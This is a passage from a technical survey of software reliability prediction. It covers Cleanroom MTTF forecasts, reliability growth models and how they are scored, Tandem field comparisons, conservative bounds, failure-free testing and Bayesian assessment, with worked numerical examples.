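Version 7 never failed. Poore and colleagues thought entering only the number of cases it had run would be too conservative, so they entered twice that number. The testers had therefore run about 100 cases on the program they were certifying. On their own, 100 cases without a failure support an MTTF of only about 44 uses at 90% confidence, and an MTTF of 473 would have needed nearly 1,100. The rest of the predicted MTTF depends on the assumption that the curve keeps rising at the same rate.

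The forecast is also sensitive to how the calculation treats the last version. When a line fitted to eight evenly spaced points is extended by one step, the last point has half the total weight, so doubling that entry raises the forecast by about 41%. The forecast of 473 also seems to be for the program after an eighth repair, but version 7 did not fail, so it needed no repair and was the finished program. Poore and colleagues estimate A at 2.13 and B at 2.00, which gives version 7 an MTTF of 2.13 × 2⁷, or about 273.

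(A reader who fits the line to the eight values in the table and corrects the bias gets about 340 for the next version, not 473. The increment had 11 failures in seven versions, so some entries must be averages, and the original fit may have used the failures one by one.)

Even if the true ratio were constant, eight runs would be too few to estimate it precisely. Exponentially distributed runs vary so widely that a rough 90% interval around 473 extends from about 90 to about 2,400. The earlier forecasts do little to narrow this interval. Versions 3 to 6 all failed sooner than predicted, lasting 156 uses in total against a forecast of 356. If the forecasts were right, four runs that short would occur about one time in eight, so this is only a weak sign that the model was too optimistic.

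Poore and colleagues were more cautious about what to tell later users. They thought the result justified putting the program into a library with a predicted reliability of 0.99, an MTTF of 100 uses. They added that showing even this at a stated level of confidence, without the curve, might take more tests. Ideally, they wrote, a selected group of users would get the program first, and half a million uses without a failure would then justify a claim of 0.99999.

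### When the ratio does not stay constant

Currit tested the assumption that MTTF grows by a constant ratio with each repair, using the failure rates that Adams had published for IBM products. He simulated a product with faults of those kinds, picked one to cause a failure with probability proportional to its rate, removed it, and repeated this many times. A constant ratio would have made the logarithm of the failure rate fall along a straight line. It fell along a curve with long stretches that were nearly straight. Currit's NASA paper concludes that the model is "useful for certification but not extended prediction".

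The bend occurs because each repair brings a smaller improvement. In a product with 1,000 faults in the proportions of Adams's first product, the first repair lowers the failure rate by 3.1% on average. After the seven most frequent faults are removed, the next repair lowers it by about 1.6%, and after the next twelve are removed, by about 0.8%. A line fitted to the early repairs and extended a long way would therefore predict too high an MTTF. Currit's simulated forecasts were good when he fitted the line to 100 or more failures, and worst when he fitted it to 50 and predicted too far ahead. The Ada testers predicted only one version ahead, but they had just eight versions to fit.

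A single bad repair can do more damage than this gradual slowing. Suppose five versions of a program have MTTFs of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 uses, and the model correctly infers that the MTTF doubles each time, so it predicts 320 for the sixth. But the repair that produced the sixth version also introduced a fault that causes a failure once in 50 uses. The true failure probability is then 1/320 + 1/50, and the MTTF is 43. As Littlewood warned, the five earlier runs could not have revealed this.

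Currit did simulate faulty repairs, assuming that up to a quarter of all repairs created a new fault, and found the model about as useful as before. However, he was looking at curves averaged over many simulated products. A buyer receives only one product, and averaging hides the effect of a disastrous last repair on any one of them.

Testing the repaired version does help. In the example, 100 further cases would expose the bad repair about 90% of the time. This makes the clean run at the end of the Ada project valuable, perhaps more as separate evidence than as one more point on the curve. In the same article, Poore and colleagues require this separation when they describe certification without a curve, where any correction invalidates the certificate.

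Adding new code also breaks the pattern. The model had predicted a reliability of 0.9957 for the first increment of the Ada program and 0.9968 for the second, but the fourth failed about every second use when the testers received it. They therefore had to start a new curve for each increment. Mills and colleagues call this the simplest treatment. They also suggest a more sophisticated one, which models the failures of each newly added part separately because older parts mature while newer ones are still failing often.

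Stopping the tests as soon as the forecast reaches the target adds a further bias. A lucky long run ends the testing and counts towards the certified forecast, while an unlucky short one leads to more testing. The final forecast will therefore tend to be too high, even if the model is right. An agreed minimum number of test cases on the last version would reduce this effect.

### A formula that both sides accept

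Mills and colleagues give technical reasons for the model, but do not claim to have proved that the MTTF grows by a constant ratio. They write that the model "should be considered a contractual basis" for certification, and say the same of the method for estimating A and B, since nobody can know the true values. Once the seller and buyer have agreed on the formula and the method, the test record gives one number, and neither can choose a more convenient formula after seeing the results. Mills and colleagues see the calculation as just a sophisticated way to average the times between failures while allowing for repairs.

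This is a reasonable defence if the number is meant to settle a payment. A cruder rule, such as paying for the program once it passes 500 random tests in a row, would have been just as binding if both sides had agreed to it. Linger similarly suggests that a buyer can make a required MTTF a condition of accepting the software. His recommendation appears in the Software Technology Support Center's *Cleanroom Pamphlet* (1995), which a US Air Force office put together for its software organisations.

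But agreeing on a forecast does not make it accurate, and managers were also meant to use it to budget for failures. If the model predicts a mean time to failure of 473 uses and the true figure is 44, users will see nearly eleven times as many failures as the manager budgeted for. The seller has little reason to object to a formula that overstates reliability. People who depend on the software but are not party to the contract, such as the patients of a hospital that buys it, have not agreed to the formula.

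### What Cleanroom projects achieved

The evidence that Cleanroom teams write good software is fairly strong. Mills and colleagues report on three projects: an IBM tool that restructures Cobol programs, a helicopter flight program for the US Air Force and a space transport planning system for NASA. The teams found more than 90% of the defects before running the programs, compared with a customary 60%, and were at least as productive as expected for ordinary development. In an early project, programmers verified about half of the product by reading and debugged the rest in the usual way. The verified half accounted for a quarter of the errors and less than 10% of the severe failures. This comparison is more informative than one with industry averages because both halves belonged to the same product, though it would still mislead if the verified half was easier to write.

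An experiment at the University of Maryland avoided that difficulty by giving student teams the same task, a message-processing program of 1,000 to 2,000 lines. According to Mills and colleagues, the results indicated better quality and productivity with Cleanroom than with interactive debugging, even for teams using Cleanroom for the first time. Results from programs that small are weak evidence of how the method would work on a product of 100,000 lines.

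Linger collected results from Cleanroom projects up to 1993, including the Cobol tool and the helicopter program. The projects totalled more than half a million lines of code. Testers found an average of 3.3 errors per 1,000 lines, counted from the first execution, and no project had more than 5.1. He says traditional software typically has 30 to 50 per 1,000 lines when unit testing starts. Some of the projects used only part of the Cleanroom method, and Linger worked at IBM's Cleanroom technology centre, which promoted it. The Software Technology Support Center reprinted his results but said it was not endorsing Cleanroom over any other technology.

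None of these results compares the MTTF predicted at release with the MTTF users later experienced. Most are counts of errors per thousand lines, which Mills and colleagues had rejected as a guide to reliability. A Cleanroom team could halve its errors and still predict an MTTF that was wrong by a factor of ten.

The most impressive field result comes from an IBM device controller, which Linger says had no errors in two years of use at more than 300 customer sites. If 300 sites each used it for the full two years and would have reported any failure, it went 600 site-years without failing, which supports an MTTF of at least about 260 years per site at 90% confidence. This is good evidence that the controller was reliable, but it cannot confirm the model's forecast because Linger does not say what the forecast was.

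Such a check would be quick for a program that is used often. If 100 customers each used the Ada program ten times a day, an MTTF of 473 would mean about two failures a day in total, and an MTTF of 44 would mean about 23. A supplier who logged uses and failures could tell the two MTTFs apart within a day or two of release.

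## Other reliability growth models and how their predictions are checked

Cleanroom's curve is one of many reliability growth models, which are based on different assumptions about the effect of a repair. Two models can fit the same failure record about equally well and still give different predictions. Researchers therefore began to score each prediction against the next failure, which is a harder test than fitting past failures.

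### Four beliefs about what a repair does

The first model dates from 1972, according to Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*. Jelinski and Moranda, and independently Shooman, supposed that a program starts with N faults, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that every repair removes one fault and adds none. After k repairs,

failure rate = φ × (N − k), and MTTF = 1/(φ × (N − k)).

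If a program has ten faults and each causes a failure once every 100 hours on average, its MTTF is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours after five repairs and 100 hours after nine. Each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Adams's data from IBM contradict the assumption that all faults cause failures equally often, since some caused them thousands of times as often as others.

Goel and Okumoto (1979) replaced the steps with a smooth curve. They treated the number of failures by time t as random, with an expected value of

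μ(t) = a × (1 − exp(−bt)), which gives a failure rate of ab × exp(−bt).

Here a is the number of failures the testers would expect if they tested forever, and b is the rate at which each fault causes a failure. Lyu considers this model indistinguishable in practice from Jelinski and Moranda's. Goel and Okumoto's failure rate falls even while the program runs without failing, whereas Jelinski and Moranda's falls only when a fault is repaired.

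Musa and Okumoto (1984) assumed that later repairs matter less. In their model,

μ(t) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt), which gives a failure rate of λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt),

where λ₀ is the failure rate at the start. The same rate can be written as λ₀ × exp(−θμ(t)), so each expected failure lowers it by the same proportion, roughly θ. This is a smooth version of Cleanroom's constant ratio. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, recommend it especially for programs whose users perform some operations much more often than others. The expected number of failures grows without limit, though more and more slowly.

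Littlewood and Verrall (1973) allowed for repairs that make a program worse. They assumed that each version has a constant failure rate, but that nobody knows the rate because the outcome of a repair is uncertain. They drew the rate of version k from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with a shape α and a second parameter ψ(k) that usually grows with each repair, for example ψ(k) = β₀ + β₁k. The average failure rate is then α/ψ(k). Averaging exp(−λt) over all possible rates λ gives

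R(t) = (ψ(k)/(ψ(k) + t))^α, and MTTF = ψ(k)/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1.

Suppose α is 2 and a repair raises ψ from 200 to 220 hours. The predicted MTTF also rises from 200 to 220 hours. The model predicts improvement over many repairs, but because it draws the new rate independently of the old one, there is a 46% chance that the new version fails more often than the one it replaced.

### One record, three forecasts

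Lyu gives a short failure record that can be used to compare the models. A program failed 24 times in 70.7 hours, at intervals of 0.5, 1.2, 2.8, 2.7, 2.8, 3.0, 1.8, 0.9, 1.4, 3.5, 3.4, 1.2, 0.9, 1.7, 1.4, 2.7, 3.2, 2.5, 2.0, 4.5, 3.5, 5.2, 7.2 and 10.7 hours. The first eight intervals and the next eight each average 2.0 hours, and the last eight average 4.9.

To fit Jelinski and Moranda's model, one tries different values of N, the initial number of faults, and keeps the one that makes the failure record most probable. For this record, that value is 29. All 29 faults were present for the first 0.5 hours, 28 for the next 1.2 hours, and so on. Multiplying each interval by the number of faults present and adding the results gives 1,010 fault-hours. The program failed 24 times, so each fault causes about 24/1,010 = 0.0238 failures per hour. Five faults remain, so the failure rate is 0.119 per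 hour and the predicted MTTF is 8.4 hours.

The table below gives the results of fitting the two smooth curves in the same way. For these models, the predicted MTTF is the reciprocal of the failure rate just after the 24th failure. The last column shows how much more testing each model predicts will be needed before the MTTF reaches 50 hours.

| Model | Fitted values | Predicted MTTF | Further testing to reach 50 hours |
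|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | N = 29, φ = 0.0238 | 8.4 hours | about 96 hours |
| Goel–Okumoto | a = 31.9, b = 0.0198 | 6.4 hours | about 104 hours |
| Musa–Okumoto | λ₀ = 0.65, θ = 0.049 | 5.0 hours | about 910 hours |

The forecasts for the next failure differ by a factor of 1.7, and the values in the last column differ by a factor of more than nine. A manager planning the rest of the project would therefore need to know which model to believe. The failure record hardly helps with that choice, since it is only about 1.3 times as probable under Goel and Okumoto's model as under Musa and Okumoto's. Lyu cites a 1986 result by Miller that different types of assumption about the faults' rates cannot be distinguished from a single failure record.

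Choosing the right model would not remove the uncertainty either. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, the record is less than four times as likely with N = 29 as with N = 24 or N = 60. Yet the MTTF is infinite if N = 24, because no faults remain, and 3.7 hours if N = 60. Lyu notes that critics have long complained about such estimates, which sometimes put the total number of faults barely above the number already found and sometimes make it infinite. Musa and Ackerman advise applying their models only to components large enough to produce enough failures, such as 5,000 lines of code with five faults per thousand lines. That is 25 faults, about as many as in this record, and seems rather low as a minimum.

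### Scoring forecasts against the next failure

To test a model fairly, the assessor fits it only to data from before the failure being predicted. For example, they fit it to the first 23 intervals between failures, forecast the 24th, and compare the forecast with the actual interval. They repeat this for every failure with enough earlier data.

For the 24th interval, Jelinski and Moranda's model gives an MTTF of 5.3 hours. The program ran for 10.7 hours. This does not prove the forecast wrong, because a program with an MTTF of 5.3 hours will sometimes run that long. The assessor therefore calculates the probability that the model gave to a failure within 10.7 hours,

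u = 1 − exp(−10.7/5.3) = 0.87.

If all the forecasts were correct, these values of u would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tenth of the failures would come in the first tenth of their predicted distributions, and so on for each later tenth. A *u-plot* shows the share of values that lie below each level. If the forecasts are correct, the plot departs from the diagonal only by chance. If they are optimistic, failures come sooner than predicted, so too many values of u are small and the plot rises above the diagonal.

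If a model always predicts twice the true MTTF, three-quarters of the values of u will fall below 0.5 instead of the expected half, and the greatest vertical distance between the plot and the diagonal will be 0.25. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test, needs about 30 forecasts to distinguish a distance of this size from chance. Assessors of a program with few failures may therefore miss even a twofold error.

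The u-plot can also miss errors that cancel out. If a model is too pessimistic early in testing and too optimistic later, its values of u may look evenly spread when pooled. Lyu describes a second plot, the *y-plot*, to detect this trend. It converts each u into −ln(1 − u), which should behave like the waiting time between events that occur at a constant average rate. If the converted values grow or shrink during testing, the model's errors are changing.

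*Prequential likelihood* compares two models' predictions. After each failure, the assessor notes the probability density each model had assigned to the time at which it occurred. For the 24th interval, Jelinski and Moranda's model gives a density of 0.025 per hour at 10.7 hours, while Musa and Okumoto's, which predicted an MTTF of 3.8 hours, gives 0.0165, a ratio of about 1.5 in favour of the first. The assessor multiplies the ratios from successive forecasts, and if the product keeps rising, the first model is predicting better. A single ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence, but ten in a row would make a factor of 58. The comparison accounts for every kind of error, including forecasts that fluctuate too much, but the better model may still predict badly.

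A consistent error can be corrected. In the example where the predicted MTTF is always twice as long as it should be, the u-plot shows that 36% of failures came within the time for which the model predicted a 20% chance of failure. When the model next gives a 20% chance of failure within ten hours, the assessor can change this to 36%. This is called *recalibration*, and it works only while the errors stay roughly the same. It uses only past forecasts and their outcomes, so the corrected forecasts can also be scored fairly. According to Lyu, it has greatly improved predictions. *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, calls it somewhat surprising that a model's past errors can be used to correct its predictions in this way.

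These methods changed the advice on choosing a model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that no model is accurate in all circumstances and that nobody can pick the best one in advance. They recommend applying several to the same program and learning which, if any, to trust. Lyu and Nikora found in the early 1990s that a weighted average of several models' forecasts seemed more accurate than the individual forecasts, particularly if some models tended to be optimistic and others pessimistic.

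A good score during testing shows only that the model predicts failures during testing. If the test cases come from the wrong operational profile, the forecasts can follow the diagonal perfectly and still mispredict failures in the customer's use.

### More flexible models

Many proposals for new models have rested on weaker evidence. The blog post *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) complains that papers of the 1970s always introduced a new model and then checked its fit to a small data set. It also asks how a model fitted to faults found in testing relates to the faults customers encounter.

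The difference between fitting past failures and predicting future ones matters more with neural networks. Lyu's survey lists a 1991 paper by Karunanithi, Malaiya and Whitley on using them to predict software reliability. A neural network does not need a formula for the effect of a repair, so it can learn, for example, that failures become more frequent whenever programmers add code, which none of the four models above can represent. But a network with dozens of adjustable weights can also reproduce a record of 24 failures almost exactly without learning anything that helps predict the 25th.

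A neural model from 2025 or 2026 needs the same test as a reliability growth model from 1972. Its developers should train it only on failures that came before the one it has to predict, and compare its forecasts with those of a simple exponential curve. Setting aside a random fifth of the failures for testing is not enough, because the network is then trained on failures from both before and after the missing ones and only has to fill in the gaps. If developers use the later failures to choose the best of many network designs, they need another set of data for the final test.

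### Nine models at Tandem

Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, compared forecasts made during testing with defects found after release for four software releases at Tandem Computers. He predicted how many defects would remain at the end of testing and checked this against the number found in the first year of use. To keep the real figures confidential, he scaled the data so that the first release had 100 defects found in 10,000 hours of testing.

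Wood fitted nine models to the first release. Another 34 defects appeared after testing, so the correct total was 134. The models gave these totals as testing went on:

| Model | After 10 weeks | After 14 weeks | After 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | 98 | 129 | 133 |
| Hossain–Dahiya | 98 | 129 | 133 |
| Weibull | 98 | 129 | 133 |
| Gompertz | 96 | 107 | 112 |
| Yamada Raleigh | 77 | 98 | 111 |
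| S-shaped Goel–Okumoto | 71 | 91 | 102 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 140 | 161 | 160 |
| Yamada exponential | 152 | 204 | 213 |
| Pareto | 757 | 735 | 462 |

Goel and Okumoto's simple exponential model did best, with a predicted total that was off by one defect. The Hossain–Dahiya and Weibull models add a parameter to it, but on these data they reduced to the same curve, so it did better than six distinct models. Some of those did very badly. The S-shaped model assumes that testers find few defects at first and then find them faster. After 14 weeks it predicted a total of 91, when testers had already found 93. Musa and Okumoto's model has no final total, so Wood had to construct one. He used the number of defects it predicted for the time when, according to the exponential model, testers would have found 90% of the remaining defects.

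The exponential model also did well on the other releases, except the second. It predicted 33, 64, 23 and 10 remaining defects for the four releases, and 34, 8, 20 and 9 turned up. The prediction for the second release was eight times too high, apparently because very few customers used that release. The second and third releases were very similar and their testing overlapped, so Wood treated them as one program to which programmers had added code during testing. He fitted one curve to the failures before the addition and another to those after it. He then shifted the failure times to where they would have been if the new code had been there from the start, and fitted a single curve to the result. This curve predicted 33 remaining defects for the combined release, and 28 turned up.

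Wood acknowledges that he adapted the method to different releases. For the fourth, he added test hours from other groups that were reporting many defects. He says he made these changes during testing, when the differences between releases were already evident. That answers part of the objection, but he also chose to fit a and b by minimising the squared differences between predicted and observed numbers of defects partly because the results agreed slightly better with the field data. Maximum likelihood, the more usual method, would have predicted 22 remaining defects for the first release, where 34 appeared, and 20 for the fourth, where 9 appeared. Its 90% interval for the fourth release ran from 51 to 106 defects in total, of which the testers had found 42, so between 9 and 64 could have remained.

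The study more strongly supports measuring testing by execution time, the processor time the program uses. For the fourth release, this gave stable predicted totals of 48 to 52 in the last five weeks, and the correct total was 51. With calendar time, the model produced no prediction until week 15, then predicted 457, and still predicted 85 at the end of testing. Calendar time keeps accumulating when a schedule conflict or a major defect stops the tests. Counting test cases also worked badly, because testers ran many short automated tests early on and longer tests put more stress on the program.

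Wood's comparison covers real releases and real customers, a check that most growth models have not had. But he predicted numbers of defects, not an MTTF. His totals count a defect once, whether one customer meets it in a year or 100 customers meet it every day. He says he avoided predicting a failure rate because hours of testing are hard to convert into hours of use. Tandem's customers ran so many configurations that its testers could hardly define a suitable operational profile. The match between 33 and 34 is therefore encouraging for a manager who has to plan repairs, but it is little help in predicting how long any one customer's system would run before failing.

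### A bound that ignores the failure times

An assessor who does not trust any of these curves can instead calculate a limit on how unreliable the program could be. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derive such a limit from only the number of faults at the start and the time the program has run. Their limit is the continuous-time form of the one that Bishop later rescaled for changes in the operational profile.

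In continuous time, a fault that causes failures at a rate λ survives T hours with probability exp(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λ × exp(−λT). This is largest at λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). N faults therefore contribute at most N/(eT), and so

MTTF ≥ eT/N.

With 20 faults and 1,000 hours of running, the MTTF is at least 2.718 × 1,000/20, or about 136 hours. For Lyu's record, with Jelinski and Moranda's estimate of 29 faults, the bound is 6.6 hours, not far below that model's forecast of 8.4. (It is not an independent check, since the number of faults comes from the same model.)

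The bound limits the expected failure rate, but a particular program can do worse. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, explain this with a single fault of the worst kind. After T hours, the fault remains in 37% of cases, causing failures at a rate of 1/T, and is gone in the other 63%, leaving a rate of zero. If all 20 faults in the example had this rate, an average of 7.4 would survive. At least eight would survive in about 47% of such programs, giving an MTTF of 125 hours or less, which is below the supposed minimum. At least 11 would survive in about 7%, giving an MTTF of at most 91 hours. A buyer who needs assurance about one program should therefore ask for some margin above the bound.

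The bound also depends on perfect repairs. If programmers need three failures on average to diagnose a fault, the bound falls to a third, or about 45 hours in the example. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that faulty repairs matter less in the long run, because a new fault is subject to the same limit, counted from the time of the repair. This is correct, but it does not help a team about to release. Suppose a repair after 990 hours introduces a new fault. After 1,000 hours, this fault has run for ten hours and may contribute up to 1/(10e), or 0.037 failures per hour. The bound on the MTTF then falls from 136 hours to about 23.

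Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several failure records. One came from an experiment in which three programs with 31 distinct faults ran side by side on random inputs. Most of the times to failure lay above the bound, and the one far below it came from a faulty repair. In two sets of industrial data collected by Musa, the MTTF varied widely and was sometimes below the bound. For a telephone switch in field use, the MTTF was sometimes more than ten times the bound. Musa's data did not include the true number of faults. For both his data and the telephone switch, Bishop and Bloomfield assumed that the true number was about 1.5 times the number already known. An assessor making a real prediction would have to estimate the number of faults before testing, for example from the size of the program. If the estimate is half the true number, the bound is twice what it should be.

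The bound is often too pessimistic because it assumes that every fault has the worst possible rate. If the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a range of 100,000 to one, the true MTTF is about four times the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield also derived a version that uses the program's initial failure rate and assumes that the faults' rates follow a gamma distribution. Given the telephone switch's initial rate of about one failure a day, this version predicted later rates, down to about one a year, to within a factor of three. Their *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* derives another less pessimistic bound by assuming that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve.

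### Why each improvement takes longer

Even with an accurate model, a long MTTF takes a lot of testing. Littlewood and Strigini applied a growth model to failures from the testing of a command and control system. After every ten failures, they compared the estimated MTTF with the total execution time so far, in the same units:

| Failures so far | Total execution time | Estimated MTTF | Time divided by MTTF |
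|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 50 | 10,089 | 375.0 | 26.9 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 392.5 | 32.0 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490.4 | 41.9 |
| 90 | 29,361 | 617.3 | 47.7 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 110 | 49,416 | 841.6 | 58.7 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896.4 | 63.0 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Reaching an MTTF of 1,054 took about 70 times that long. Total execution time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the MTTF grew less than fourfold.

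This has two causes. The later repairs lowered the failure rate less because the most frequent faults were already gone. The ten repairs after the 40th failure lowered it by about 0.80 failures per 1,000 units of time, and the last ten lowered it by only 0.17. The program also failed less often, so the testers had to wait longer for each failure. The last ten failures took nearly five times as long as the ten after the 40th. Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen the same pattern in their work. They attribute it to the shortage of information in a failure record, which no better model can overcome, and conclude that growth models can support only relatively modest targets.

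Bishop and Bloomfield's bound limits the ratio in the last column. If the MTTF is at least eT/N, then T divided by the MTTF is at most N/e, so the ratio cannot rise forever in a program with a finite number of faults, provided that repairs are perfect. A ratio of 70.1 requires N to be at least 191. If the estimated MTTF is right, the command and control system still had at least 61 faults after the testers repaired 130.

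## Testing the release version without failures

A growth model requires an assumption about how repairs affect a program. *Failure-free testing* avoids this assumption. Testers freeze the version they plan to release, run it on a set number of cases drawn from the operational profile, and accept it only if none of them fails. The calculation is simple, but people often overestimate what a pass proves, and the test rejects many good programs.

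### The number of tests

Suppose a program handles a random demand correctly with probability r. If the demands are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability rⁿ, and a less reliable program passes with a smaller probability. A tester who wants such programs to pass at most one time in ten must choose n so that rⁿ is no more than 0.1. For a confidence level c, the rule is

n = ln(1 − c)/ln(r), rounded up.

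With r = 0.999, an MTTF of 1,000 demands, and c = 90%, this is −2.3026/−0.0010005 = 2,301.4, so the tester needs 2,302 cases. Poore and colleagues tabulate the result for other targets:

| Reliability per use | 90% confidence | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 45 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Going from 90% to 99.9% confidence triples the number of tests, but demonstrating a tenfold higher MTTF takes ten times as many. When r is close to 1, n is roughly the MTTF multiplied by 2.3 for 90% confidence, by 3.0 for 95% and by 4.6 for 99%.

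The 90% means that a program that misses the target has at most a 10% chance of passing, not that a program that has passed has a 90% chance of meeting the target. Poore and colleagues warn against the second reading, but they also write that someone who tests often in this way can expect the claims to be true at least 90% of the time. That is correct across all tests, including those that ended in refusal, but it can be badly wrong for the certificates alone. Suppose 1,000 programs take the test of 2,302 cases, and 990 of them miss the target with an MTTF of 500 while ten meet it with an MTTF of 2,000. About ten of the 990 pass (1%), and about three of the ten (32%). The test has wrongly certified only 1% of all the programs, but about three in four of its certificates are wrong.

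### Good programs that fail

A program can also exceed the target and still fail a case by chance. For a target MTTF of 100 at 90% confidence, the tester runs 230 cases. A program whose true MTTF is 200 passes them all with probability 0.995²³⁰, or 32%, so the tester rejects it about two times in three.

Poore and colleagues suggest allowing a few failures. If the tester accepts up to k failures in m tests, m must be large enough that

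Σ (from j = 0 to k) of C(m, j) × (1 − r)ʲ × rᵐ⁻ʲ ≤ 1 − c,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the m tests fail. The left side is the chance that a program exactly at the target has k failures or fewer. For the same target with k = 2, the tester needs 531 cases. The two formulas give these chances of refusal:

| True MTTF | No failures in 230 tests | Up to two failures in 531 tests |
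|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 68% | 50% |
| 500 | 37% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 2% |

The extra 301 tests help a program with an MTTF of 500 a great deal, and one with an MTTF of 200 only a little. They also mean that the tester may be certifying a program with two known faults. Repairing the faults would void the certificate, but buyers of safety-critical software usually insist on the repair, so this method is rarely practical for them.

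A developer who has to pass the strict test must aim well above the target. To have a 90% chance of running 230 cases without a failure, a program needs an MTTF of about 2,200, which is 22 times the MTTF that will be certified.

### Starting from a belief about the program

The buyer usually wants to know how likely it is that this particular program meets the target. Calculating this requires a probability from before the test, as the example of the 1,000 programs showed. In *Bayesian inference*, the assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown pfd. The assessor multiplies it by (1 − pfd)ⁿ, the chance of n successes, and rescales the result to add up to 1, which gives a new distribution called the *posterior*.

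The simplest prior is uniform, with every pfd between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n successes, the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and its mean, which is also the probability that the next demand fails, is

mean pfd = 1/(n + 2).

After 2,302 successes, this is 1/2,304, or about 0.0004. The probability that the pfd is below a limit b is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹, almost the same as the earlier formula. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) shows that the Bayesian method always needs exactly one test fewer, for example 4,602 instead of 4,603 for 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.001.

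A mean pfd of 1/2,304 does not imply an MTTF of 2,304 demands. The average of 1/pfd is infinite here, because the posterior gives too much weight to very small values of the pfd, each with a huge MTTF. The chance of getting through m more demands without failure is a safer figure to quote. With a uniform prior, this chance is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) after n failure-free tests, so a program that has passed 2,302 tests has an even chance of surviving another 2,303 demands.

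The uniform prior is also a strange belief about software, because it makes a pfd between 0.900 and 0.901 as likely as one below 0.001. Other priors give quite different answers. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, imagine three assessors whose priors come from the beta family, a flexible set of distributions between 0 and 1. For calculating the expected pfd, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* demands. All three assessors expect a pfd of 0.0001 before testing. The table shows the pfd that they and an assessor with the uniform prior should expect after 10,000 tests without a failure.

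| Prior | Equivalent earlier experience | Expected pfd after 10,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 failure in 2 demands | 1 in 10,002 |
| Beta(2, 20,000) | 2 failures in 20,002 demands | 1 in 15,001 |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 1 failure in 10,001 demands | 1 in 20,001 |
| Beta(0.1, 1,000) | a tenth of a failure in about 1,000 demands | 1 in 110,001 |

The three assessors agreed before the test and saw the same results, but they now differ by a factor of seven. An expert would probably struggle to justify choosing one of these priors over the others. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that people judge probabilities well when they learn quickly whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true pfd.

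### Stating one or two beliefs and assuming the worst about the rest

With *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, rather than a full prior. The calculation then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the most pessimistic result.

Strigini and Povyakalo need a single belief, the probability P that the program has no faults of the kind that matter. Such a program has a pfd of zero under every operational profile, so this belief stays valid when customers change how they use the program, as long as they need it to do the same things. Evidence for it comes from proofs, inspections and the record of earlier products from the same team. The remaining probability, 1 − P, could be spread over the possible values of pfd in any way. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst way is to put all of it on one value q. After n successes,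 the chance of surviving m more demands is then

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ]/[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The probability of survival is lowest for an intermediate q, because a program with a large q would have failed during the tests and one with a tiny q will probably survive. If P = 0.5 and the program has passed 1,000 tests, its probability of surviving the next 1,000 demands is lowest at a q of about 0.00088. A program with that pfd had a 41% chance of passing the tests, so the probability that the program has no faults rises from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41), or 71%. In the remaining 29% of cases, the program again has a 41% chance of survival, which adds 12%. The program therefore survives with a probability of at least 71% + 12% = 83%. With P = 0.9, the bound is 97%.

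For comparison, suppose the assessor keeps P = 0.5 but spreads the other half of the probability evenly over all values of pfd. Strigini and Povyakalo call the apparent caution of this kind of assumption deceptive. It implies that a faulty program fails half the time on average, yet it gives a survival probability of 99.95%. The first few dozen tests would have exposed nearly all the faulty programs that this assessor imagined, so the tests seem to have ruled out almost all of them.

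Over a longer future (a larger m), the bound falls back towards P, because the tests cannot rule out a very rare fault. A single failure reduces P to zero for that version, and the worst case is then very bad. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, since a maker whose supposedly faultless product fails will normally take it out of service and look for the cause.

Justifying P is harder. An assessor may argue that the team's last ten products had no faults, but can know only that none were found. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing "no faults" with "a pfd so close to zero that it makes no difference over the period in question", a claim that a long service record can support.

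Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, asked how much clean tests can raise the belief that a program has no faults at all. He needed two beliefs, a probability θ that the pfd is zero and a probability x that it is above some value y. In the worst case, the belief after n successes is

θ/[1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ].

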